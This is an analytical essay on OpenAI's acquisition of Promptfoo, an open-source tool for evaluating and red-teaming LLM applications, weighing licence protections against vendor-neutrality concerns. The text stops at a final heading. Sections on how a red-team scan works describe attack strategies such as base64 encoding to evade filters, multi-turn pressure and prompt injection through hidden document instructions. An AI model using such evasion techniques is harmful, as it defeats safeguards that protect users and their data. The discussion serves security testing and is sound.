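# OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo: the open-source licence and vendor neutrality

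## Promptfoo, its sale to OpenAI and what was promised

Promptfoo is a free, open-source program for testing applications built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers use it to compare models and prompts on their own tasks, and to look for security holes by attacking their own applications. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded a company of the same name in 2024. It maintains the program and sells a platform for large businesses built on top of it. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying the company.

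Developers who use Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's models and those of Anthropic or Google are now using a tool that OpenAI owns. The code is under the MIT licence, a permissive licence that lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell it if they keep the copyright and licence notice. The dispute over the sale is about whether that licence protects users well enough, or whether they also need an owner that doesn't sell models of its own. Critics worry about vendor neutrality, which means treating all suppliers' models alike in support, defaults and scoring, and being seen to do so. How much an owner could affect any of these depends on how the tool produces its results.

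### How an eval works

An eval is a repeatable test that runs a model or AI application on fixed inputs and scores the outputs. Promptfoo users describe the test in a text file. The short example below follows the pattern of Promptfoo's tutorial *GPT vs Claude vs Gemini*, in which models from three companies answer the same riddles.

```yaml
prompts:
  - 'Solve this in one sentence: {{riddle}}'

providers:
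  - google:gemini-3.8-flash
  - openai:gpt-6-luna
  - anthropic:messages:claude-opus-5-5

tests:
  - vars:
      riddle: 'What gets wetter as it dries?'
    assert:
      - type: icontains
        value: towel
  - vars:
      riddle: 'What has hands but cannot clap?'
    assert:
      - type: icontains
        value: clock
      - type: llm-rubric
        value: commits to a single answer
```

The first block holds the prompt, with a placeholder in double braces for the riddle. The second lists the providers, Promptfoo's connectors to the models or applications under test. Promptfoo supports more than 60, according to its *Getting started*, including connectors to models that run on the user's own machine. Each entry under "tests" supplies a riddle and one or more assertions, the rules that decide whether an output passes.

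When the user starts the eval, Promptfoo puts each riddle into the prompt in turn and sends the result to all three models, which produces six answers. It then checks each answer against its assertions. The "icontains" rule is fixed code that passes an answer if the word "towel" occurs anywhere in it, in capitals or not. A simple search can't determine whether an answer is noncommittal, so for the "llm-rubric" rule Promptfoo sends the answer and the rule to another model, called the grader or LLM judge, which determines whether the answer passes. The choice of grader when the user names none is one of the points on which ownership could matter. The user then sees a grid with a row for each test and a column for each model. Each cell shows the answer and whether it passed.

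In the tutorial's own run, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview all solved the riddles, so the results did not separate them. Promptfoo then added two assertions to every test. One failed any answer that took longer than five seconds. The other scored length, giving full marks up to 100 characters and falling linearly to zero at 1,000. Gemini then failed some tests on speed. The user decides what counts as a good answer, including whether it must be quick and short, so two users with different priorities can get quite different results when they compare the same models in Promptfoo.

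The programmer Simon Willison ran a more serious eval on his own machine, which he describes in *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals* (2025). Guarino had written the tests to find out how well models answer questions about SNAP, the American food-stamp programme. One asked whether someone with a drug felony conviction could be eligible in Kentucky, and checked the answer for the word "YES". Another asked what to do after a letter of refusal, and had a grader check that the answer mentioned an appeal or a fair hearing. Across models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the run produced 78 passes, 47 failures and 50 errors, and Promptfoo reported a pass rate of 44.57%. The errors occurred because Willison had stored his Google access key under the wrong name, but Promptfoo still counted them in the total of 175. Without them the rate would be 62.4%, so someone who reads only the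 summary line of an eval can be misled even when the tool's owner is unbiased.

### How a red-team scan works

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. In an ordinary eval the user writes the questions, but in a red-team scan Promptfoo generates questions meant to make the system fail.

The red-teaming edition of Promptfoo's *Getting started* uses an AI travel agent as its example. The user first describes the agent's purpose, which is to help an anonymous budget traveller plan a trip. The description also says that the traveller should not be able to get information about anyone else. The user then specifies the target, which is the address where Promptfoo can reach the agent, and picks plugins. Each plugin is a module that generates test inputs for one kind of failure. A plugin for leaks of personal data might ask the agent for another customer's itinerary.

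A blunt request like that often fails, so the user also selects strategies, which wrap the plugins' inputs in disguise or pressure. Promptfoo's *Architecture* gives a range of them. A simple one is base64, an encoding that turns readable text into characters that a filter for suspicious words may not recognise. More elaborate strategies spread the attack over several turns of conversation.

The scan sends several hundred inputs to the target, and a grader judges the replies. When an attack fails, the program can write a follow-up based on the failed attempt, and it continues until an attack succeeds or it reaches a set limit. The user then gets a report on the vulnerabilities, with their severity, the exact inputs and outputs, and suggested fixes. Ownership matters here because the program can fetch its attacks from Promptfoo's own cloud service, which is known as remote generation, whereas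 a local eval sends prompts straight to the model's provider.

### The company before the sale

Webster began the project while he led LLM engineering at Discord, a chat service, where his team was shipping AI products to 200 million users. Existing security scanners couldn't handle an AI that a user could talk into misbehaving, so he wrote a tool on nights and weekends, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. D'Angelo came from Smile Identity, an identity-verification firm, where he had been vice-president of engineering and head of AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz provided $5 million in seed funding.

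The product was first used to compare prompts and models, then moved towards security. Webster and D'Angelo write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that this was because they saw large businesses among their customers holding back AI products, mainly over security, safety and other behavioural risks. Insight Partners led a second funding round of $18.4 million in July 2025. By then Promptfoo had raised about $23 million; The Next Web gives $23.4 million, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) gives $23.6 million. The company had grown to 23 people when it agreed to the sale.

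Promptfoo's value is less certain. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* cites the financial database PitchBook for a valuation of $86 million after the July 2025 round. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* cites the same database for about $119 million. Only the lower figure is tied to a date and a funding round. Neither is the price OpenAI paid, which the companies did not disclose.

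Press coverage of the sale mixes usage figures from two dates. In July 2025 Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack*, reported that over 125,000 developers were using the open-source tool and more than 30 Fortune 500 companies were running the platform in production. Insight Partners' press release for the same round, *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million Series A to Build Definitive AI Security Stack* (2025), gives "over 100,000" developers. In March 2026 the founders reported that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool at some point, that 130,000 were active each month, and that its users included teams at more than 25% of the Fortune 500, or over 125 companies. The Next Web reported the sale with the July 2025 figures, in which the number of developers is about a third of the total Promptfoo claimed in March 2026.

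The figures of 30 and 125 companies are also not directly comparable. The 30 ran the platform in production, while the 125 each had some team that relied on Promptfoo, which may mean only a few engineers using the free version. Promptfoo's repository page lists the rival model developers OpenAI and Anthropic as users.

### The sale and the plan for Frontier

OpenAI bought Promptfoo for OpenAI Frontier, its platform for companies that build and run AI agents. An agent is a program in which a model carries out tasks by itself, and OpenAI markets the ones on Frontier as "AI coworkers". Frontier had launched a month earlier, on 5 February 2026, and its first customers included Uber, State Farm, Intuit and Thermo Fisher Scientific. Its agents can work inside a company's customer records, data warehouses and internal ticketing systems. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup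 Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026), Frontier is meant to ensure that each agent has suitable guardrails and access to data. This access makes prompt injection dangerous, because an agent that can open the customer database may obey an instruction that someone has hidden in a document it reads.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would use Promptfoo's technology to make automated red teaming a native part of Frontier. Security tests and evals would run within the workflows in which companies develop their agents, and companies would get reports and records to show to those who oversee them. D'Angelo wrote on LinkedIn the same day, in a post that CRN quotes, that the Promptfoo team would go on building "inside OpenAI Frontier". The people who maintain the free tool therefore also have a commercial OpenAI product to build. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, part of its developer documentation,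 now recommends Promptfoo for open-source work and offers large customers a managed service called OpenAI Red Teaming.

The announcement was of an agreement, and the closing was still subject to "customary closing conditions". The sale most likely closed between 10 and 16 March, though this has to be inferred. On 10 March the law firm Willkie (2026) wrote that it "is representing" Insight Partners in the sale, which suggests that the deal was still open. A privacy notice that Promptfoo (2026) updated on 13 March still named Promptfoo, Inc. as the operator, but this is weak evidence because a subsidiary can keep its name. D'Angelo then changed the front page of the code repository to read "Update (March 16, 2026): Promptfoo has joined OpenAI", whereas the founders had written "is joining" a week earlier.

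### The promises

OpenAI and the founders made their commitments to users in several places within about a week, and the wording varies. OpenAI's post on X appears here as The Next Web reported it, and D'Angelo's comment on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, is paraphrased.

| Speaker | Place and date | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announcement on its website, 9 March 2026 | "we will continue building the open-source project" |
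| OpenAI | Post on X, 9 March 2026 | Promptfoo stays open source under its current licence, and existing customers keep their support |
| Webster and D'Angelo | Promptfoo's blog, 9 March 2026 | "Promptfoo will remain open source"; it "will continue to support a diverse range of providers and models" |
| D'Angelo | LinkedIn, 9 March 2026 | "We'll continue maintaining the project, accepting contributions, supporting multiple providers and models" |
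| D'Angelo | Hacker News, after the announcement | The licence stays the same, support for multiple providers goes on, and so do reviews and releases |
| Promptfoo | Front page of the repository, 16 March 2026 | "Promptfoo remains open source and MIT licensed" |

OpenAI promised the least in its own announcement, where it mentioned neither the licence nor support for rivals' models. The company could publish later versions under a different open-source licence, or drop the connector to Claude, and still be "building the open-source project". OpenAI made its commitment on the licence only in the post on X. The commitment on other companies' models came from Webster and D'Angelo, who represented Promptfoo's owners and were about to hand the company over.

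Even under the founders' wording, Promptfoo could lose many of its 60 or so providers and still support a "diverse range" of them. It could also keep a connector to a rival's model without treating that model as well as OpenAI's. A neutral tool would also have to be even-handed in which models it uses by default and in how it scores answers, and none of the six statements covers either. None has an end date or a minimum term. Their legal weight depends more on the licence than on anything in a blog post.

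The repository notice is the only one of the six that names the MIT licence. It describes the current licence but makes no commitment about later versions. By mid-April 2026, Promptfoo had removed the date from the notice and changed "has joined OpenAI" to "is now part of OpenAI", but had left the sentence about the licence unchanged.

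## The case that users are protected

Besides pointing to the promises, people who welcomed the sale argued that OpenAI has its own reasons to keep Promptfoo neutral and can give the project more money and research than a startup could. Two further arguments are that bias would be visible in public code, and that Promptfoo's previous owners would probably have sold it eventually anyway.

### A small and friendly reaction

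Few developers commented in public. The user Areibman posted the news on Hacker News, where it had 21 points from reader votes after five hours. Two weeks later it had 28 points and seven comments, most of them congratulations or hopes that the project would stay maintained. One developer, who had used Promptfoo from the start, wrote "I really really hope the open source project stays maintained". Another told the founders that they had built an industry standard. A third called Promptfoo the best open-source tool for testing AI security and asked whether OpenAI would extend it to block an agent's harmful actions in live use. D'Angelo himself raised the future of the open-source project, saying he would ask about it if he were a reader. In the first five hours, nobody asked whether OpenAI might favour its own models.

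Ten days after the Promptfoo announcement, OpenAI said it was buying Astral, which makes free tools for the programming language Python. The Hacker News thread by ibraheemdev, *Astral to Join OpenAI*, reached 1,454 points, about fifty times the Promptfoo total, because Astral has a much larger audience. Developers had downloaded uv, Astral's most popular tool, more than 126 million times in the previous month, according to Willison (2026) in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*. Promptfoo had 130,000 active users a month.

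The developer Siddhesh Surve, in *The "Vibe Check" Era of AI is Dead*, called the purchase of Promptfoo "a brilliant strategic move" for OpenAI and invited readers to debate whether they trusted the company to keep the tool fully open, but nobody commented. There is no sign of a larger debate on Reddit, X, LinkedIn or GitHub.

Some of the praise came from people with ties to the deal. Zane Lackey of Andreessen Horowitz, one of the investors selling the company, commended the founders for "building in the open". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, who runs a security-testing firm, as saying that the purchase "made a lot of sense". He added that he didn't know enough about Promptfoo to say more. O'Reilly also advises OpenClaw, an AI agent project whose founder had joined OpenAI in February.

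This evidence is too thin to show whether users trust the new owner, so the arguments have to be judged on their merits. Most of the 130,000 users may be content, or they may not have noticed who owns the tool.

### Anyone can read the code

Promptfoo's code is public, so anyone can check how the program calls each model and how it scores the answers. If OpenAI changed either to favour its own models, someone would notice. The MIT licence would let that person reverse the change in their own copy and share the result, so OpenAI couldn't keep the tool biased for long.

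Suppose the connector to Claude cut answers off after 500 words, while the connector to GPT allowed 2,000. Claude would then fail tests that called for a long answer. A user would find the cause by comparing the two connectors, which Promptfoo keeps in the same folder of its repository. The repository also records each change as a dated commit, with 8,187 commits by mid-April 2026, so a user could find out when the limit had changed and under whose name.

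Users can inspect some of the scoring without reading any code. Since December 2025, they have been able to see the complete prompt that Promptfoo sends to the grader, according to Promptfoo's *Release Notes*. If that prompt rewarded a habit typical of GPT, such as a certain layout, a user could spot it and write a different prompt.

Public code protects users only if competent people look at it. The Next Web counted more than 248 contributors to the project and, citing Promptfoo's website, named teams at Anthropic and Google among its users. Their involvement may be the best reason to expect someone to catch a crude bias. An engineer at Anthropic who saw Claude do worse in Promptfoo than in other tests would have the skill and the motive to find out why.

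Webster had argued for openness long before the sale. In *Democratizing Generative AI Red Teams*, a podcast with an Andreessen Horowitz partner (Webster and Midha, 2024), he said that perhaps five large AI companies could afford specialised red teams and that everyone else was "left in the dark". He wanted open-source tools that any developer or company could use to find the same problems. Webster has since sold his own tool to one of those large companies, which is still consistent with his position if everyone else keeps full use of it. The open licence therefore matters to his argument as well as to existing users.

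The argument is strong against a bias that someone writes into the public code, but weaker where the result depends on something else. A grader is itself a model, and reading Promptfoo's code won't reveal why that model scores one answer above another. It won't explain the attacks that the program fetches from Promptfoo's servers either. Neglect is a separate problem because it leaves no bad change to reverse. If OpenAI took two months to support a new Claude model, users would see the delay, but somebody would have to write the missing code.

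### OpenAI's interest in a neutral tool

The argument from self-interest does not require anyone to trust OpenAI's good intentions. It has three premises:

1. Developers use Promptfoo because it compares models from several suppliers.
2. If OpenAI favoured its own models, those developers would leave.
3. OpenAI would lose more from their departure than it would gain from the bias.

If all three are true, OpenAI does best by keeping Promptfoo neutral. Surve puts this most plainly, writing that an evaluation tool "is useless if it only evaluates one provider" and that developers need "a neutral battleground" for comparing models. He thinks Promptfoo can survive only if it stays open source and works with everyone's models.

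Promptfoo's record before the sale supports the first premise. In November 2025, the team added support for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Promptfoo. Users could reach the Claude model through Anthropic or through Google's or Amazon's cloud services. A month earlier, the team had added support for OpenAI's and Anthropic's kits for building agents. Developers who want to try each new model when it comes out need this work to continue. If OpenAI stopped adding support for new Claude or Gemini models, these developers would notice within weeks, and many would have little reason to stay.

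A subtler bias would drive away fewer users. Developers leave over a bias only if they notice it, and a small advantage for GPT in the scoring could look like a real difference in quality. In this case the argument from self-interest depends on the argument from openness, because fear of losing users restrains OpenAI only to the extent that users can find out what it has done.

The third premise is the weakest, and Surve doesn't defend it. OpenAI bought Promptfoo for use in Frontier. The subtitle of OpenAI's announcement mentions only Frontier, and the open-source project gets half a sentence on what the two teams will do next. According to *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo for Agent Security*, an analysis by the research firm Sacra, OpenAI wants security to be part of its agent platform so that cautious customers don't have to buy a separate tool later. If Promptfoo makes Frontier easier to sell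 to a bank or an insurer, OpenAI can profit from the purchase even if every Claude user abandons the free version.

Those departures would barely show in OpenAI's accounts, since users of the free tool pay nothing. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is roughly $109 million a day, while the highest reported valuation of Promptfoo before the sale was about $119 million. Some paying customers may leave too. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* argues that companies using several suppliers' models have a reason to prefer a security vendor outside any one supplier's platform, even though Promptfoo still works with all of their models.

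Frontier also gives OpenAI reasons to keep supporting its rivals' models in Promptfoo. The diagram on OpenAI's Frontier page includes customers' own agents and third-party agents alongside OpenAI's. Some of those other agents may run on Claude or Gemini, and a company that gave them access to its customer records would want to test them too. The free tool can also bring in business. Sacra points out that enough developers at large companies already use Promptfoo to introduce OpenAI's way of testing agents to their teams. OpenAI would lose that route to new customers if those developers dropped Promptfoo because it handled Claude badly.

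These are good reasons to keep the connectors working, but weaker reasons to compare models fairly. To find out whether a Claude agent can be tricked into leaking a customer's address, OpenAI needs a working connection to Claude and a good set of attacks, but it doesn't need a scoring system that treats Claude and GPT evenly. Surve himself writes, approvingly, that owning the testing layer lets OpenAI make its models the "safest" to deploy by default. A supplier with that aim has something to gain from how a test measures safety.

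In June 2026 OpenAI began recommending Promptfoo to customers of OpenAI Evals, its own evaluation product, which it was closing (OpenAI, 2026). Those customers need a tool that works well with OpenAI's models, so OpenAI now has another reason to maintain Promptfoo, though not necessarily to treat Claude and Gemini equally.

### Money and access to research

Webster and D'Angelo based their own case mainly on resources. Promptfoo had 23 people, some of them in sales and operations, to keep up with every major model, invent new attacks and serve large businesses. OpenAI has far more money, as well as researchers who build the models and the systems that run them. With that support, they argued, the team could produce a better tool than it could alone, and because the tool stays open, users would benefit too.

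The founders wrote that OpenAI offered "access to research at the model and inference layers". Inference is running a trained model to produce an answer. An outside tester sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. Someone inside the company can also learn how its engineers trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and may work out sooner which attacks will get past that training. The founders called the sale "the fastest and most impactful path forward" for their work, and Webster said in OpenAI's announcement that it would let them "accelerate" that work.

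But more resources for the team don't necessarily mean more for the free tool. Srinivas Narayanan, OpenAI's chief technology officer for business applications, praised the team's engineering and said OpenAI was excited to bring its capabilities "directly into Frontier". He didn't mention the open-source project. The improvements that the founders described would also go into OpenAI's "model and infrastructure layers", and users who run Promptfoo with Claude on their own machines may see little of them. Working at OpenAI also doesn't give the team inside knowledge of Claude or Gemini, so it may get better at testing GPT in particular, which would help GPT's users most.

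OpenAI's money is also limited. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company "remains far off from profitability". A company under pressure to reduce its losses may well look first to cut work that brings in no revenue. Willison raises another risk in his post on Astral. In his experience, an acquisition made for both a product and its staff can end up being for the staff alone. If OpenAI moved Promptfoo's engineers to other work, its wealth would not help the free tool.

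Still, the acquisition plausibly gives Promptfoo access to more resources. Its maintainers no longer need to raise another funding round to keep their jobs, and OpenAI could pay for the free tool's upkeep with a tiny fraction of its revenue if it made that a priority.

### Venture funding was no guarantee either

Users could not have counted on Promptfoo staying independent, because it depended on venture capital. Venture capital funds invest in order to sell their stakes later at a profit, usually when another company buys the startup or when it lists on a stock exchange. If Promptfoo had failed to grow, it might have run out of money, and if it had succeeded, its owners would have had a reason to sell. On this view, users lost less in the March 2026 sale than a comparison with a permanently independent Promptfoo would suggest.

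Python developers had the same worry earlier about Astral. Willison writes that they had been uneasy about a single venture-backed company owning such an important tool ever since uv became popular. When OpenAI bought Astral, a developer wrote in the Python discussion forum thread *OpenAI to acquire Astral* that he had never understood how the company would make money, and that the purchase explained it. He questioned whether it was wise to depend on tools from companies "that can just be bought".

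Douglas Creager, who works at Astral, was more hopeful in a comment that Willison quotes. He wrote that nobody can guarantee how an owner's motives will change over the years, which was why Astral had released its tools under permissive licences. If the worst happened, users could take the code and carry on without the company. Promptfoo's users have the same right under the MIT licence, as they did under the previous owners. His point is that users should rely on the licence whoever the owner is, because any owner can change its mind or sell.

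This is a fair answer to anyone who thought Promptfoo's independence was permanent, but it doesn't show that one owner is as good as another. The startup had no model of its own to promote, and it earned its money from customers who tested many suppliers' models, so it would have lost income directly if Claude users had stopped trusting the tool. A security firm with no models to sell could also have bought Promptfoo and given its investors their exit. An eventual sale did not have to be to a company like OpenAI, which competes with the companies whose models Promptfoo tests.

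## The case that a model developer should not own the test

OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, a tool that companies use to decide whether to buy from OpenAI. In many fields, people with that kind of stake in a result have to step aside, however honest they are. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties, for example, gives up the case even if nobody shows that the shares would have changed the verdict. Critics of the sale apply similar reasoning to Promptfoo.

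Critics of the acquisition often treat three claims as one: that OpenAI will bias the tool towards its own models, that it could do so without anyone noticing, and that buyers will distrust the tool even if nobody biases it. Each claim needs different evidence. Someone who is sure that OpenAI will behave well can still expect buyers to distrust Promptfoo.

### OpenAI will tilt the tool

This prediction about OpenAI's conduct needs at least a motive, and Ashley (2026) unintentionally supplies one in *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises*. Mitch Ashley is an analyst at the research and advisory firm Futurum, whose research found that 78% of chief information officers see governance, compliance and data security as top barriers to wider use of AI. He points out that OpenAI can't earn revenue from companies that fail to meet their own requirements, and he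 praises the purchase because Promptfoo's tests can get stalled projects approved. But this also means that OpenAI earns more when its customers' agents pass, which gives it a reason to prefer lenient tests for its own agents.

Ashley expects OpenAI's commercial plans for Frontier to create pressure to restrict support for other companies' models, which would test the promise to keep supporting them. He therefore advised companies that use Promptfoo with several suppliers to assess straight away how hard it would be to leave. He doesn't himself predict biased scoring. His article discloses that his firm, Futurum, has worked with companies the article mentions. Ashley holds no shares in any of them. Futurum also advises technology buyers, who may want more advice if they are worried about lock-in.

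Promptfoo could also come to favour GPT without anyone intending it. Suppose the maintainers have a free week and can either fix a fault in the Claude connector or add a test that a large Frontier customer wants. They would probably add the test, as most engineers would. After a year of such choices, Promptfoo would work better with GPT than with Claude.

TinyFish's *Who Owns the Trust Layer*, an unsigned newsletter article, compares this kind of drift with two failures in finance. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it other services, which made up more than half of the fees Enron paid it. Credit-rating agencies charged the companies whose debt they rated, and many of their ratings before the 2008 crisis were too high. TinyFish argues that in both cases commercial incentives gradually changed what the firms looked at, and that this didn't require bad faith.

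That account is generous to Andersen, whose staff shredded Enron documents, but the comparison is still useful. Andersen only depended on Enron for fees, whereas OpenAI owns Promptfoo. But a Promptfoo user can run the same questions through another program, while investors had no way to redo Andersen's audit.

None of these critics gives an example of OpenAI biasing Promptfoo in its own favour. Ashley and TinyFish wrote within days of the announcement, before one could have appeared. The critics show that OpenAI has a motive, which is a good reason to watch the company but not enough to conclude that it will act on that motive.

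### OpenAI could tilt it without anyone noticing

The case depends on whether users could detect a bias, whatever OpenAI intends. They could find a crude one, such as a shorter length limit for Claude, by reading the public code. The choice of tests is harder to check. TinyFish argues that whoever owns the tool influences which failures are discovered, and that this is "subtler than skewing results, and harder to detect from outside".

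A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose GPT gives away personal data in 10% of the attacks that try for it, and obeys hidden instructions in 20% of the attacks that use them. Claude has the opposite weakness, with 20% and 10%. A scan with 100 attacks of each kind finds 30 failures in each model. Now suppose the owner has put more work into attacks on personal data, so that the same scan contains 160 of those and only 40 with hidden instructions:

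| Scan | GPT failures | Claude failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 data attacks, 100 hidden instructions | 10 + 20 = 30 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| 160 data attacks, 40 hidden instructions | 16 + 8 = 24 | 32 + 4 = 36 |

Claude now appears to fail 50% more often than GPT, even though every attack was fair and the grader judged every reply correctly. A user who read the code would find nothing wrong with any single test. The owner might even have an innocent reason for the mix of tests, such as customers asking for more data-leak tests.

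A careful user could still catch this by checking the results for each kind of attack, or avoid it by choosing the mix of attacks themselves. The risk is greater for someone who accepts the default selection and reports only the total. A grader that gave higher scores to text in the style of its own model family could distort the total in a similar way.

The previous owners could have done all this too, but they had no model of their own to favour. OpenAI does, and the possibility of hidden bias matters mainly because the risk of being caught would no longer restrain the company.

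### Buyers will distrust it even if nobody tilts it

This claim holds even if OpenAI never does anything wrong. *OpenAI Acquired the Auditor* (2026), a post on a little-known personal blog, explains it through what a company can write in a security report. Before the sale, a company could say that it had attacked its OpenAI-based application with an independent tool and found no critical weaknesses. Now it has to say that the tool belongs to OpenAI. The tool may run exactly as before, and the findings may be just as sound, but the company can no longer tell a regulator or a customer that the tool is independent. For some readers, that independence was the reason to treat the findings as evidence.

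The company under test bought the tester, so the post has it backwards when it compares the deal to an audit firm buying a stake in a company it audits. The actual arrangement is arguably worse, because the people who maintain the test now work for a company whose products it measures.

Even a buyer who thinks OpenAI is probably honest may prefer another tool. A bank's security officer might put the chance of bias at only one in twenty, but checking Promptfoo for hidden bias would take weeks. Choosing another tool that works about as well avoids that work and an awkward question from the bank's auditors. OpenAI loses too, because even an honest good result for GPT is less convincing when it comes from OpenAI's own tool. A good result for Claude would be more convincing, since OpenAI had no reason to want it.

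Sacra makes the commercial version of this argument, writing that the "real risk is procurement trust, not product compatibility". It expects the choice of testing tool to move from developers, who care mainly whether it works, to security and purchasing departments. Companies that use only OpenAI's models may be satisfied with the tests built into Frontier. Sacra states no stake in the deal. It names competitors that could gain but no customer that has left Promptfoo, so its argument is a forecast.

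The Next Web, a news site with no evident stake, reported that developers had adopted Promptfoo believing it belonged to their community and not to any one vendor. The article doesn't quote a user who said so. Legally, the company belonged to its founders and investors, and developers had only a licence to the code. Still, an engineer at Google could recommend Promptfoo to colleagues in 2025 without helping a direct competitor, but can't now that OpenAI owns it.

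A commenter on Hacker News feared that teams building on Claude or Gemini would lose their independent testing tool. It's unclear whether the commenter has a stake in the matter, but the fear is reasonable. Those teams can still use Promptfoo, but it's no longer independent because OpenAI, their supplier's main rival, owns it.

Anthropic and Google have teams that use Promptfoo, so they would have had good reason to object. No public statement on the sale has come to light from either company or from a maker of a rival testing tool. Companies often avoid commenting on a competitor's purchases, so their silence is weak evidence of what they think. The published criticism therefore comes from analysts, journalists and individual developers, and some of it overlaps. TinyFish, for instance, repeats Ashley's advice that companies should define their governance requirements before they choose a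 platform.

### What independence would require

OpenAI accepts that a developer shouldn't rely only on its own tests. In *Strengthening safety with external testing* (November 2025), it wrote that outside assessors provide "additional protections against self-confirmation". OpenAI could apply the same principle to Promptfoo without selling it.

The most thorough step would be to hand governance to a foundation, which could own the project's name and decide what goes into each release, with seats for people from other model developers and from the tool's users. OpenAI could still pay the engineers, but it couldn't overrule the foundation. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, announced a similar plan when he joined OpenAI in February 2026, saying that the project would move to a foundation and stay independent, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A month later, OpenAI announced the Promptfoo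 purchase without mentioning a foundation. TinyFish also noted that no barrier between the open-source project and OpenAI's commercial product had been announced.

Disclosure would be easier. Promptfoo could name OpenAI as its owner in every report that compares OpenAI's models with others, so that managers who have never seen the repository would know. Maintainers could also declare their financial interest in OpenAI when they change how the tool handles a rival's model.

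Published rules for defaults would address the less visible kinds of bias. They could state how the maintainers choose the grader for users who don't name one, which attacks a standard scan includes, and how soon a new model gets support, whichever company made it. Users could then point out when the maintainers broke a rule. Without such rules, it is hard for users to tell whether the maintainers are deliberately neglecting a rival's model or are just busy.

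OpenAI already recommends something similar for formal assessments. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessors increasingly need to disclose, including the system tested, the methods, the checks on the results and the "evaluation harness" (the software that runs the test). Promptfoo is this kind of software, so a company that used it and followed the list would have to name it in its report, but not necessarily say who owns it.

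Neither the purchase announcement nor the other promises of that week provide for separate governance, conflict-of-interest rules or rules for defaults. OpenAI may have internal rules, but buyers can't read them and so can't rely on them.

### OpenAI's rules for outside assessors

Eight months after the Promptfoo announcement, OpenAI set out rules of this kind for people who test its models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its safety work from inside the company. The pilot's protocols cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, publication and dispute resolution.

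Transluce, one of the four organisations, gave its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The non-profit takes no payment from OpenAI for its six weeks of work, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for confidential information to be removed. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take complaints to that committee.

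Apollo Research has similar terms. OpenAI may request redactions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to the terms quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

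These rules still leave OpenAI with considerable control. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes to their access" and couldn't see the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But outsiders can at least see many of the restrictions and argue about them, as Von Arx did.

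Promptfoo, which OpenAI wholly owns, would fail the conflict policy of Apollo Research, one of these assessors. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate, and removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in its subject. Goodfire could have ended up in the same position as Promptfoo. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

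AEF-1, a weaker standard, would let an evaluator owned by OpenAI, as Promptfoo is, test Claude. This set of minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor to control them, according to Bak-Coleman (2026) in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He considers this a loophole. Even so, AEF-1 requires more disclosure than OpenAI promised for Promptfoo's reports.

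### A test library is not an audit

Defenders of the sale can reply that Promptfoo was never an auditor. An auditor decides what to examine, reaches a verdict and signs it for outsiders to rely on. In an ordinary Promptfoo eval, the user decides what to test and what counts as passing. OpenAI's guide for customers leaving OpenAI Evals describes tests that a team can keep beside its own code and adapt as its needs change. If a team requires the answer to contain the word "towel", OpenAI's ownership doesn't change whether the word is there. A team choosing a model for its own product also doesn't have to convince anyone else, so rules written for auditors would do little for it.

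The reply is good for evals with fixed rules, but much weaker for red-team scans, where the user leaves many of an auditor's decisions to Promptfoo and a grader. It is also weaker when a company shows its results to others, which the reports planned for Frontier are meant to allow. If a bank gives its regulator such a report on an agent built on GPT, the regulator can fairly ask who made the test.

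TinyFish, which criticises the sale overall, concedes that most teams skip red teaming because it is outside their normal work. If Frontier runs the attacks automatically, more agents will get some testing before they reach customers' data. A company that would otherwise do no testing is probably safer with a test from its own supplier, even if it can't present the result as independent.

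## What the MIT licence guarantees

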